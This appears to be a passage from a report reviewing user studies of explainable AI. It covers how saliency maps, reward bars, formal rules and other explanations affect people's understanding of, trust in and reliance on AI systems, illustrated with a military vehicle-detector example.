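### Why no display won at Oregon State

A team at Oregon State University varied the explanation instead of the user. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2019) first reported the experiment, and *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2020) added measurements of effort and an analysis of the participants' backgrounds. The 124 participants were students who had never taken an AI course and were not majoring in computer science. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controlled a tank and, at each of 14 decisions, had to attack one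 of four objects on the map. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if the tank or its allies were damaged.

One group saw no explanation, and another saw saliency maps. A third saw bars showing the agent's expected reward of each type, like the breakdown of the drone's low and high passes. The fourth saw both the maps and the bars. At each decision, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did along with any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions for four basic ideas, such as that the agent tried to maximise its score.

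Only the group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with none. The reward bars were particularly good at revealing one flaw. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its allies at random in order to explore. It no longer did so, but it still predicted penalties for harming them, even when it was attacking an enemy. All eight participants who noticed this flaw had seen reward bars. The evidence that saliency maps had a particular strength is weaker. Ten of the 15 participants who noticed that the agent became reckless when it was about to die had seen the maps, but seven or eight would be expected by chance, since about half of all participants had seen them.

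The prediction results were much less orderly, and each of the four groups did best at several decisions. At one decision, an enemy tank threatened a friendly city, and 77 per cent of participants wrongly predicted that the agent would attack the tank. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack. Most of those who predicted correctly had seen reward bars, which showed that destroying a fort was worth more. At a later decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong, apparently because they also needed the maps to see how much the agent considered its own health.

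At three other decisions, the group with no explanation did best and the group with both did worst. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health, which someone with no explanation could predict with a simple rule. Participants who had seen both explanations got it wrong because they tried to combine health, allegiance and other factors. Averaging over all 14 decisions would have cancelled out these differences, so finding no best display overall does not mean that the displays made no difference.

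#### The cost of showing both

Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. Those who saw both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. The researchers also calculated how long the combined display should have taken if its costs simply added up:

expected time with both = time with neither + (time with maps − time with neither) + (time with bars − time with neither)

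The group with both maps and bars took longer at every decision, and felt more time pressure, than the sum predicted. But the combined display contained more than the two separate displays put together, because it let people open up to four rows of maps, while the maps-only display had one. The extra time may have come from reading more maps, relating them to the bars, or both, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

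Participants who saw the bars reported greater mental demand than those who saw only maps, by about half a standard deviation. The reasons they gave for their predictions suggest that they also looked at the game less. Those who saw only bars cited the current state of the game in an average of 9.1 of their 14 predictions, compared with 11.6 for those who saw no explanation.

#### What the participants already knew

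Most participants were experienced gamers, and about half were engineering students. The table shows how strongly each background correlated with the quality of the final description. A figure of 1 would mean a perfect match, 0 would mean no relation, and a negative figure would mean that people with that background did worse.

| Explanation | At least ten hours of strategy games | Engineering student |
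|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Saliency maps | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Reward bars | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| Both | −0.19 | −0.10 |

Gaming experience helped people who had to infer the agent's priorities from its behaviour, but made little difference when the bars displayed those priorities. This resembles the Minecraft result, where the status phrase helped people with less skill. However, some of these groups had only four or five non-gamers, so a few unusual answers could have produced much of the pattern. Neither background was closely related to how well people predicted the agent's next move.

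Dodge, Anderson and colleagues later suggested, in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no coherent model of its world. It had learned how much reward to expect from each action, but not what would happen next. The team therefore built a new agent that planned by predicting future states of a game based on StarCraft II, and they showed its predictions as a branching diagram. In a study of 22 students, the 11 who saw the full diagram made 48 remarks about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw a version without the look-ahead.

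This shows greater engagement with the explanation, but not necessarily better understanding. The larger diagram offered more to talk about, and when people complained that it was confusing, the researchers counted those complaints as bug reports. They came to think that users also needed a procedure for working through explanations, so they adapted the Army's after-action review.

### Experts reading formal logic

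Some engineers would give an autonomous system explicit rules in formal logic to avoid the problem of explaining a neural network. A person could then read the rules before a mission and check that they permit only acceptable behaviour. Signal temporal logic is a common choice because it can express conditions over time. For example, the formula G[470,491](z < 1.69) means that z must stay below 1.69 from time 470 to 491. With F in place of G, z would have to be below 1.69 at least once in that period.

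Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested in *STL* whether people could check rules written in temporal logic. They first reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable. None had tested the claim by asking people other than the authors to interpret the specifications.

Their own experiment used a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to avoid the stationary red players and bring the flag home. Each of the 62 participants saw 30 starting positions, each with a set of rules for the blue team. For each one, they had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some would let blue lose, or whether no plan could obey them. Some participants came from the general public and others from research groups that specialise in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying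 and checking systems. They received extra pay for correct answers.

On average, participants were right 45 per cent of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped once they had found one winning plan, when they needed to look for a losing one. A safety reviewer who makes this mistake will approve dangerous systems as well as safe ones.

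People who were more familiar with formal methods were modestly more accurate (a correlation of 0.28), but they were no better at recognising their mistakes. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The other 49 were more confident when they were right, but only by about an eighth of a standard deviation. A commander would therefore learn almost nothing about whether an answer was right by asking someone in either group how confident they were.

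Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods often write specifications but seldom check them by hand. They suggest that training in auditing or quality assurance, where people look for ways rules can fail, might be better preparation for this checking. If so, testers may benefit more from practice at finding failures than from a developer's knowledge of the notation.

The experiment also tested whether other formats help people who can't read formulas, by presenting some rule sets as formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Translation removed the unfamiliar symbols, but participants still had to do the hard part, considering every plan that the rules allowed. Siu and colleagues propose asking people to choose the valid rule set from several, or showing example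 plans alongside the rules, but they did not test either idea.

### AI background and the situation

Knowledge of computing may also affect how people read explanations in ordinary language or pictures. In a case study reported in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), Ehsan and Riedl found hints that people's professional and educational backgrounds affected how understandable they found an explanation and how much confidence it inspired. The differences were greatest between people with and without technical knowledge of computing. Ehsan and Riedl proposed giving the same explanation to engineers and passengers of self-driving cars to see whether the two groups perceived it differently. Designers would also need to know which group made better use of the explanation, which this test would not show.

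Charles River Analytics, a company that led one of the DARPA programme's developer teams, concluded more broadly that explanations need to be "highly tailored to their scenario" (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*). Tailoring an explanation to a scenario is different from tailoring it to a type of person. In the Oregon State experiment, the same students with the same display did well at one decision and badly at the next, so the designers could not have worked out what to show at each point from a profile of each student.

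Druce and colleagues also found that people formed wildly wrong mental models of AI systems and were often hard to talk out of them. This makes tailoring harder, because an explanation that corrects one user's mistake may be irrelevant to a user who has made a different one. Tailoring also cannot help with every system, because many agents that seemed to perform well turned out to be so brittle that the team considered them unsuitable for explanation. These lessons come more from the team's years of experience in the programme than from a controlled comparison.

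### Matching explanations to fixed traits

If explanations affect people differently, a designer might use a questionnaire to choose each user's explanations. It could cover age, education, personality, or need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking). A questionnaire requires few resources, and the interface would be tailored to each user from the first day.

The evidence for tailoring explanations to users' traits is poor. Nimmo and colleagues, in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024), found that these traits had little predictive value, and questioned whether designers should pursue this kind of personalisation. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that, among participants with the same level of expertise, some relied too much on the AI and others did not. Each person's rate of overreliance stayed stable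 throughout the study, yet personality scores barely predicted it. Earlier research had found a significant correlation with need for cognition, but this study found only a marginal one.

Knowledge closer to the task may be more useful. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, cites earlier findings that financial literacy predicts how people respond to automated financial advice, and that people who overestimate their own performance rely too little on an accurate AI. An analyst who wrongly believes she is better than the detector may need to see her own record more than another saliency map.

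That also makes self-reported expertise a risky basis for choosing explanations. Siu and colleagues had to lower some participants' ratings of their own familiarity with formal methods because a few thought everyday arithmetic counted as formal logic. The solo build in Paleja and colleagues' study was a better measure because it showed how well each person did the actual work. A military unit could similarly test its analysts on a set of photographs before deciding how much explanation to give them. Even so, the test would measure their skill only on that day, and it wouldn't account for how busy they were during a mission.

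### Matching explanations to observed behaviour

A different approach is to monitor how a user works with the AI and adjust the support as she goes. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* recommends this because its personality measures could not reliably identify overreliers in advance. The system only has to detect overreliance, without identifying its cause.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) sets out the necessary measurements. The user makes an initial decision, sees the AI's recommendation and then decides again. Whenever the two disagree at first, the researchers record whether she switches to the AI's answer. The switch rate is the share of all these disagreements in which she does. Over-reliance is the share in which she switches when the AI is wrong, out of the cases where it is wrong, and under-reliance is the share in which she refuses to switch when it is right, out of the cases where it is right.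 Suppose two analysts each disagree with the launcher detector 12 times:

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the detector was right | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Switched when the detector was wrong | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Switch rate | 75% | 75% |
| Over-reliance | 75% | 25% |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 0% |

The two analysts have the same switch rate, but the first needs help recognising the detector's mistakes and the second mostly doesn't. The system can tell them apart only if it has data on which vehicles really were launchers. Researchers have that data from the start, but in the field it may arrive weeks later or never, so a military system would probably have to include practice cases with known answers.

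It would also need a lot of them. *Adjust for Trust* gave each participant 30 problems, with AI assistants that were right 71 or 64 per cent of the time, or about nine or eleven AI errors per person. Only errors that contradict the person's first answer count towards over-reliance. An assistant that was right 95 per cent of the time would make one or two errors in 30 problems, so it would take longer to find out whether a user can catch its mistakes.

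Software can also learn from past users which support to give. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca and colleagues treated each form of support as an action and used recorded interactions to learn a policy, a rule for choosing the action in each situation. This avoids experimenting on people who are doing real work, but the program can learn only about kinds of support that someone has already tried.

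The researchers trained some policies to make people's decisions more accurate and others to teach people about the subject. The first kind consistently improved accuracy, but the second succeeded only in specific instances. Designers therefore have to decide which goal they want before they personalise explanations. An analyst who will always have the detector may need only accurate decisions, but one who might lose it during an operation also needs to learn the subject.

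A learned policy might improve accuracy by finding one form of support that suits nearly everyone, rather than by tailoring support to each user. To tell the difference, researchers would need to compare the policy with the best single form of support, given to all users. They would also need to check that the policy still works for people unlike those in the records. Bayesian teaching has a similar limitation, since it depends on how well its stand-in for the learner resembles the real one.

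Designers could also let users ask for explanations, as Anderson and colleagues recommend, so that a busy operator can wait until she has attention to spare. She would have to notice that she needs an explanation, but Siu and colleagues' experts were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. She would also have to choose an explanation that helps, but the Minecraft experts gave better ratings to a cobot whose explanations slowed them down.

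## When explanations change trust and reliance

An explanation can make people trust an AI more without changing how often they follow its advice. It can also lead them to follow that advice more often without helping them notice the AI's mistakes.

### Why trust ratings are not enough

An analyst may follow the launcher detector despite distrusting it, or trust it but still check every launcher it reports because a false report would have serious consequences. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) add that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, which does not show that it is right.

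*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation (0.425) between people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI and how often they followed its advice. The ratings therefore accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. A commander who used such self-ratings to identify analysts who follow a detector too readily would miss many of them.

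Different questionnaire items can also give different results. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people make meal-planning decisions for diabetes with an AI's help, and gave each person one of six interface designs. The 18 people who saw written explanations rated the AI's reliability at 4.72 before the task and 5.56 after it. Their trust ratings fell from 5.17 to 4.89, a change small enough to be due to chance. Whether a team reported an improvement would therefore have depended on which question it asked.

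*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds and colleagues, 2019), a DARPA-funded study at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes a robot that learned to open medicine bottles from human demonstrations. The robot combined a model of what its hand sensed with a grammar of the steps in the task. People who saw live displays of the robot's internal decisions trusted it more than people who read a text summary. However, the explanations that best fostered trust did not necessarily come from the parts of the system that contributed most to opening bottles. A designer who keeps only the display that earns the most trust may therefore leave out the component that contributes most to the robot's performance.

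The programme's team at the University of Texas at Dallas studied first impressions of an AI. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (Nourani and colleagues, 2021), people used an AI that recognised activities to check whether cooks in videos had followed a set of kitchen rules. Some people started with rules that the AI handled well, and others with rules that it handled badly. Those who saw its strengths first made more errors because they followed it too readily, a case of automation bias. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but they underestimated what the AI could do.

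This result is hard to reconcile with the diagram by DARPA's psychology team, in which a better mental model leads to better performance. The people who saw the AI's strengths first understood its abilities more accurately but performed worse. The result also suggests that if a supplier opens a training course with the detector's best results, analysts may learn what it can do but not check it enough.

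### Counting the cases that matter

The simplest way to measure appropriate reliance is to count how often a user's final answer matches the AI's when the AI is right and differs when the AI is wrong. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view and found it in ten of their 22 experiments. The weakness of this measure is that it counts agreement as reliance.

Suppose an analyst sorts 100 vehicles into launchers and other vehicles without looking at the detector's answers. She gets 80 right, the detector gets 90 right, and their errors are unrelated. She will agree with the detector on about 72 of its 90 correct answers and disagree with it on about eight of its ten wrong ones. The traditional count treats both as appropriate reliance, so she would score about 80 out of 100 without having used the detector.

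Schemmer and colleagues avoid this by having the user answer once before she sees the AI's advice and again afterwards. As Raees and Papangelis describe it, their approach uses two ratios:

relative AI reliance = (cases where the user was first wrong, the AI was right, and she switched) ÷ (all cases where she was first wrong and the AI was right)

relative self-reliance = (cases where the user was first right, the AI was wrong, and she stayed) ÷ (all cases where she was first right and the AI was wrong)

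A perfect user would score 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. If there are only two possible answers, the first is 1 minus the under-reliance rate used in *Adjust for Trust*, and the second is 1 minus the over-reliance rate used there.

To see why both are necessary, suppose the detector can label a vehicle only "launcher" or "not a launcher", and analysts initially disagree with it about 100 vehicles. The detector is right about 60 of them, so the analysts are right about the other 40.

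| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the detector was right (of 60) | 36 | 48 |
| Stayed when the detector was wrong (of 40) | 24 | 12 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Followed the detector (of 100) | 52 | 76 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 60 | 60 |

Without explanations, the analysts followed the detector 36 times when it was right and 16 times when it was wrong. With explanations, these figures rose to 48 and 28. The analysts gained 12 correct answers and lost 12 others, so their accuracy did not change even though they followed the detector 76 times instead of 52. A study that reported only one of these measures would miss part of this result.

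The analysts also became worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, they switched in 60 per cent of the cases where the detector was right and 40 per cent of those where it was wrong, a difference of 20 percentage points. With explanations, the rates were 80 and 70 per cent, a difference of only ten points. Accuracy held up because the detector was right in most of the disagreements. If p is the share of disagreements in which it is right, and the ratios stay the same, then for every 100 disagreements:

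change in correct decisions = 100 × [0.20 × p − 0.30 × (1 − p)]

If the detector is right in 80 of the 100 disagreements, the explanations add ten correct decisions. If it is right in 50, they lead to five fewer correct decisions. An explanation that only persuades people to agree with the AI can therefore look helpful when the AI is accurate.

Some real explanations have raised one ratio and lowered the other. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was between 0.3 and 32.9 per cent higher when explanations included examples than when they showed only features. Relative self-reliance was between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent lower with examples than with no explanation. These ranges are wide, so the true effects could be trivial or large, but examples seem to have made people more willing to give up their own answers, whether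 wrong or right.

A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found a small overall gain with a similar weakness. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave combined advice and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice into parts. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 per cent of the time) than without (40.0 per cent). The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ between the two.

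The ratios can also change the conclusion of a published study. Chen and colleagues concluded that users tend to follow AI suggestions even when they are wrong. Their data show how answers changed after people saw the AI's suggestion:

| First answer and AI's suggestion | Cases | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User wrong, AI right | 481 | 200 | 281 | Relative AI reliance 0.42 |
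| User right, AI wrong | 203 | 109 | 94 | Relative self-reliance 0.54 |

People relied too much on the AI when its mistakes led them to wrong answers in 94 cases they would otherwise have got right. But they were also wrong in 281 cases where the AI had offered the correct answer. An interface designed only to make these users more sceptical would have addressed overreliance, the smaller of the two problems.

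Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach and two use the dominance view. Under the dominance view, researchers also count cases where the user and the AI agreed at first, and they assess whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Two papers that report "appropriate reliance" may therefore be counting different cases.

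### Why people accept wrong answers that come with explanations

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) cites many experiments in which explanations failed to produce appropriate reliance and several in which they made it worse. Explanations were supposed to reduce overreliance because users who saw a bad reason should realise that the answer was wrong. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for these results, some with better evidence than others.

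#### The explanation as a sign of competence

People may take the presence of an explanation as evidence that the AI is competent, whatever the explanation contains. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations without any information raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones did. The paper compares this to an older finding in social psychology that people were more likely to let someone use a photocopier if the person added that they had to make copies, even though this reason gave no new information.

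Overreliance can't be fully explained by people taking any explanation as a sign of competence. In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people given hard-to-follow explanations overrelied about as much as people who saw only the AI's answer. If any explanation worked as a sign of competence, the first group should have overrelied more.

#### The explanation that nobody reads

Users may also skip the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants gave an answer, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 11 times out of 15, and answered again. In the second round of the study, the researchers tested attention by hiding an instruction to choose the wrong option in one of the explanations. Although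 these participants had already passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed the instruction.

Spillner and colleagues first suspected that people were clicking at random, but those who answered quickly were no less accurate. A better clue was that the AI had agreed with the participant's first answer in every failed test. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

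This habit saves time, but a mistake shared by the user and the AI can go unnoticed. If the analyst and the detector both misidentify a tanker as a launcher, she is unlikely to read the explanation that might have exposed the error. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios would also miss the problem, because they exclude cases where the user and the AI agreed at first.

When the AI disagreed, participants switched 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. Longer explanations held their attention. A text kept people on the second decision about four times as long as no explanation did, and a bar chart about three times as long. Both formats also made people more likely to switch, but that did not necessarily mean they switched in the right cases:

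| Group | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% | 14 |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 |
| Text, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 |
| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 |

People with no AI experience who read a text explanation were easy to persuade and could barely tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Experienced people did better with text, but with bar charts they switched more often when the AI was wrong. Spillner and colleagues present these figures as exploratory and did not test the differences between the groups. They also introduced the text and the bar chart in the second round, along with a new AI model, so the explanation format was not the only thing that changed.

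#### Checking that costs more than it returns

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh, mostly without noticing, the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, so overreliance is not an unavoidable human failing. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the answer. They think this explains why explanations failed to reduce overreliance in many earlier studies. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a meal from a photograph, and the explanation listed the AI's estimate for each ingredient. Checking every ingredient was about as much work as estimating the whole meal.

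A simple version of the argument in numbers is that checking pays if:

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose the detector is wrong about one vehicle in 20, a check catches half of its errors, and each false report wastes two hours of someone's time. The average check then saves three minutes (0.05 × 0.5 × 120), so a one-minute check is worth doing but a five-minute check isn't. An explanation can therefore help by making the check shorter or by making errors easier to see. If the check caught 90 per cent of errors, it would save 5.4 minutes on average, and even a five-minute check would be worth doing.

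The same calculation shows why people may check less as AI improves. If the detector is wrong about only one vehicle in 100, the original check saves just 0.6 minutes. An army would treat some errors, such as a strike on the wrong vehicle, as far more serious than this calculation does, but an analyst's behaviour depends on how serious errors seem to her while she works through her queue.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five experiments with 731 online participants. An AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and it was right 80 per cent of the time. People working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5 per cent of the time, so participants had no general reason to prefer the AI's judgement to their own. The explanation was the AI's path, which the researchers either highlighted on the maze or wrote out as a list of directions. When the AI was wrong, its path went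 through a wall.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Added a highlighted path to an easy or medium maze | No clear change |
| Added a highlighted path to a hard maze | Lower |
| Replaced written directions with a highlighted path in a medium or hard maze | Lower |
| Coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall in a hard maze | 0 per cent |
| Raised the bonus for a correct answer in a hard maze from 1 cent to 50 cents | Lower |

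These results fit the argument well. In an easy maze, people could find the exit themselves, so the highlighted path saved them little work. In a hard maze, following the highlighted path was much quicker than solving the maze, and people caught more of the AI's errors. Written directions made them match each word to a step on the grid, which removed the advantage. The 0 per cent result came from only 15 people, but it suggests that few people knowingly accept a wrong answer.

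The last experiment measured how much people would pay for explanations. They would pay more for those that made checking easier. Participants chose between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and a smaller payment for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment after each choice to find where people valued the two options equally. People gave up about 17 credits more for an explanation in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

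It is less clear how far the result extends beyond mazes. The maze explanation contains everything a person needs to judge the answer, because a path that crosses a wall must be wrong. A saliency map on a photograph doesn't show whether the answer is right, so the analyst still has to identify the highlighted tube herself. A planned drone route drawn over a map of air defences is closer to the maze, because the operator can see where it enters a danger zone. Vasconcelos and colleagues also wrote the explanations themselves and made them perfectly accurate, but real systems can't guarantee accurate explanations.

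### Making people think before they rely

If people skip explanations, designers can make them harder to skip with cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that interrupt a quick decision and make the user think. An interface might ask the user to decide before it shows the AI's answer, or make the user wait to see it. In the cost-benefit account, these features increase the time or effort it takes to rely on the AI without thinking.

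Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three cognitive forcing designs with ordinary explanations in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The cognitive forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, so people did better when the AI was wrong. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a team that chose its interface by questionnaire would again have chosen badly.

The gain in overall accuracy is less certain. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the forcing functions also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers. In the worked example, moving from the right-hand column of the table to the left-hand one would mean that people accepted 12 fewer of the detector's mistakes but also 12 fewer of its correct answers. Overreliance would fall sharply while accuracy stayed the same, so a drop in overreliance does not by itself show that people are deciding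 better.

Cognitive forcing helped most among people with a high need for cognition, who already enjoy thinking hard. In a military unit, it might therefore be least useful to the people whose careless decisions it is meant to prevent.

Other studies of deciding first have found different effects. Spillner and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which it improved the joint performance of people and AI, and one by Fogliato and colleagues in which it made people less likely to agree with the AI. In Spillner and colleagues' own data, people who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it. This helps an analyst whose first answer was right, but it may also make her less likely to correct a wrong one.

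Asking people to reflect after they have seen the AI's answer has not clearly worked either. Chen and colleagues tested one design in which the AI asked questions about its suggestion and another in which users entered their own confidence, but neither significantly improved accuracy. A design that displayed the AI's confidence beside the user's did improve accuracy, although Raees and Papangelis list showing an AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. Chen and colleagues' study had only 18 people for each design, too few to be conclusive.

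Forcing also takes time on every item, including the many the AI gets right. A more selective interface would change only when a user's trust seems too low or too high. *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing a supporting explanation when trust is low. A doubtful user has a reason to read the explanation critically, and it may stop her from dismissing a correct answer. The paper predicts that this would reduce under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance, and would work better than always showing explanations. Such a system would need a good estimate of the user's trust.

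Deciding first also makes reliance harder to measure. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people for an answer before showing them the AI's, because researchers need that first answer to calculate the two ratios. Answering first is also a cognitive forcing function. If it makes people more cautious, the published figures will understate how much an analyst relies on a detector whose label is already on the photograph when she opens it. Twenty of the 22 experiments used people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI.

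A military unit could reduce the distortion by asking its analysts for a first answer on only a small random sample of items. It would be harder to find out whether they read the explanations. Eye-tracking software could record where they looked, but, as Spillner and colleagues recognise, people who know that someone is measuring their attention may read more carefully.

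## Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation improves a decision only if the person would have decided worse with the AI's answer alone. To test this, researchers need three groups: one that works without AI, one that sees only the AI's answer (the prediction-only condition in DARPA's evaluation framework), and one that sees the answer with an explanation.

Suppose analysts identify 70 per cent of vehicles correctly by themselves, 80 per cent when they see the launcher detector's label, and 78 per cent when they see the label with a saliency map. The label alone raises accuracy by ten percentage points, and adding the map lowers it by two. A study without the label-only group would compare 78 with 70 and report that explainable AI had raised accuracy by eight points.

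### Three groups and two tasks

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison with 300 people recruited online. Two of the researchers, Laura Marusich and Jonathan Bakdash, worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real people. Half the participants judged whether each person had a high income, and the other half judged whether each defendant had reoffended within two years.

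The explanations were rules called anchors. An anchor lists a few features that are enough to determine the AI's answer, whatever the other features are. For the launcher detector, an anchor might be "long body and a tube on the back" if the detector would answer "launcher" for almost any vehicle with both.

| | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the AI | 83.85% | 69.18% |
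| Effect of the AI's answer, compared with no AI | Higher accuracy | No significant difference |
| Effect of adding the rule to the answer | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| People who beat the AI, answer only | 0 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| People who beat the AI, answer and rule | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

In the income task, people who saw the AI's answer and the rule were clearly more accurate than people who worked alone. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without a group that saw only the answer, they could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the explanations had helped.

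Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to spot its mistakes. The rules did not improve that ability. They also did not slow people down noticeably, which may mean few people studied them. The researchers had expected the rules to help more people outperform the AI, but in the reoffending task fewer did so with the rules than without. The numbers are too small to show that the rules did harm.

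With 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a medium-sized effect but might have missed a small one. It also tested only one kind of explanation, on people with no special knowledge of either subject.

### Measures that favour the wrong explanation

Many earlier experiments judged explanations by how much people liked or trusted them, or by how people did on a proxy task, rather than by the quality of people's decisions. A proxy task is an artificial task that stands in for the real one, such as predicting what the AI will answer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such measures identify the explanations that help people decide.

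In one study, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients in a plate of food. It was right 75 per cent of the time. One explanation showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Either could expose a mistake. For a plate of apples and beets, the ingredient list included avocado and bacon. For churros with chocolate, the similar plates held sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

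In one experiment, 183 people did a proxy task in which they saw the true fat content of food and predicted what the AI would decide. They trusted explanations that showed similar plates of food more than explanations that listed ingredients, and preferred them. In another experiment, people saw the AI's recommendation and judged the food themselves. They trusted and preferred the ingredient list, but recognised the AI's errors better with the similar plates. Ratings in the proxy task happened to be higher for the more useful explanation, but they did not predict which one people would prefer in the real task.

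Buçinca and colleagues expected a difference because people who have to predict the AI's answer must study its explanation, while people making their own decisions can ignore it. Their third study had a similar problem, because participants talked through their reasoning as they made decisions, which may have made them think harder than they normally would. A military team that watches analysts talk through their use of a prototype could overestimate how carefully the analysts will use it in an ordinary shift.

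This also limits what several of the DARPA programme's results can show. In the test with the barn and the flagpole, and in the one with EQUAS's four written rules, participants predicted an AI's behaviour but made no decisions of their own. Ratings can be even less informative. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when the explanations revealed the bias.

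### Beating both the person and the AI

Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together decide better than either does alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked for it in earlier studies where explanations had seemed to help. They found that people with an AI usually did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
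|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat content of food | 46% | 75% | 74% |

Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which their AI was about as accurate as people, because when an AI is much more accurate, an explanation can look helpful just by persuading people to follow it. Their studies had 1,626 participants in total and used beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. For the reviews, the researchers paid a bonus for accuracy above 90 per cent, which nobody could earn by just copying the AI.

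One group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer. The other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted words or sentences that supported either the AI's answer alone or each of the two possible answers. An "adaptive" version showed evidence for only the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was high, and for both answers when it was low. For the LSAT questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments based on a test preparation book.

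In all three tasks, people working with an AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly increase their accuracy. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when people saw only the AI's confidence figure, and 88 per cent when they saw highlights supporting the AI's answer. Highlights chosen by a person were no better than those chosen by software, so poor explanations were probably not the main problem.

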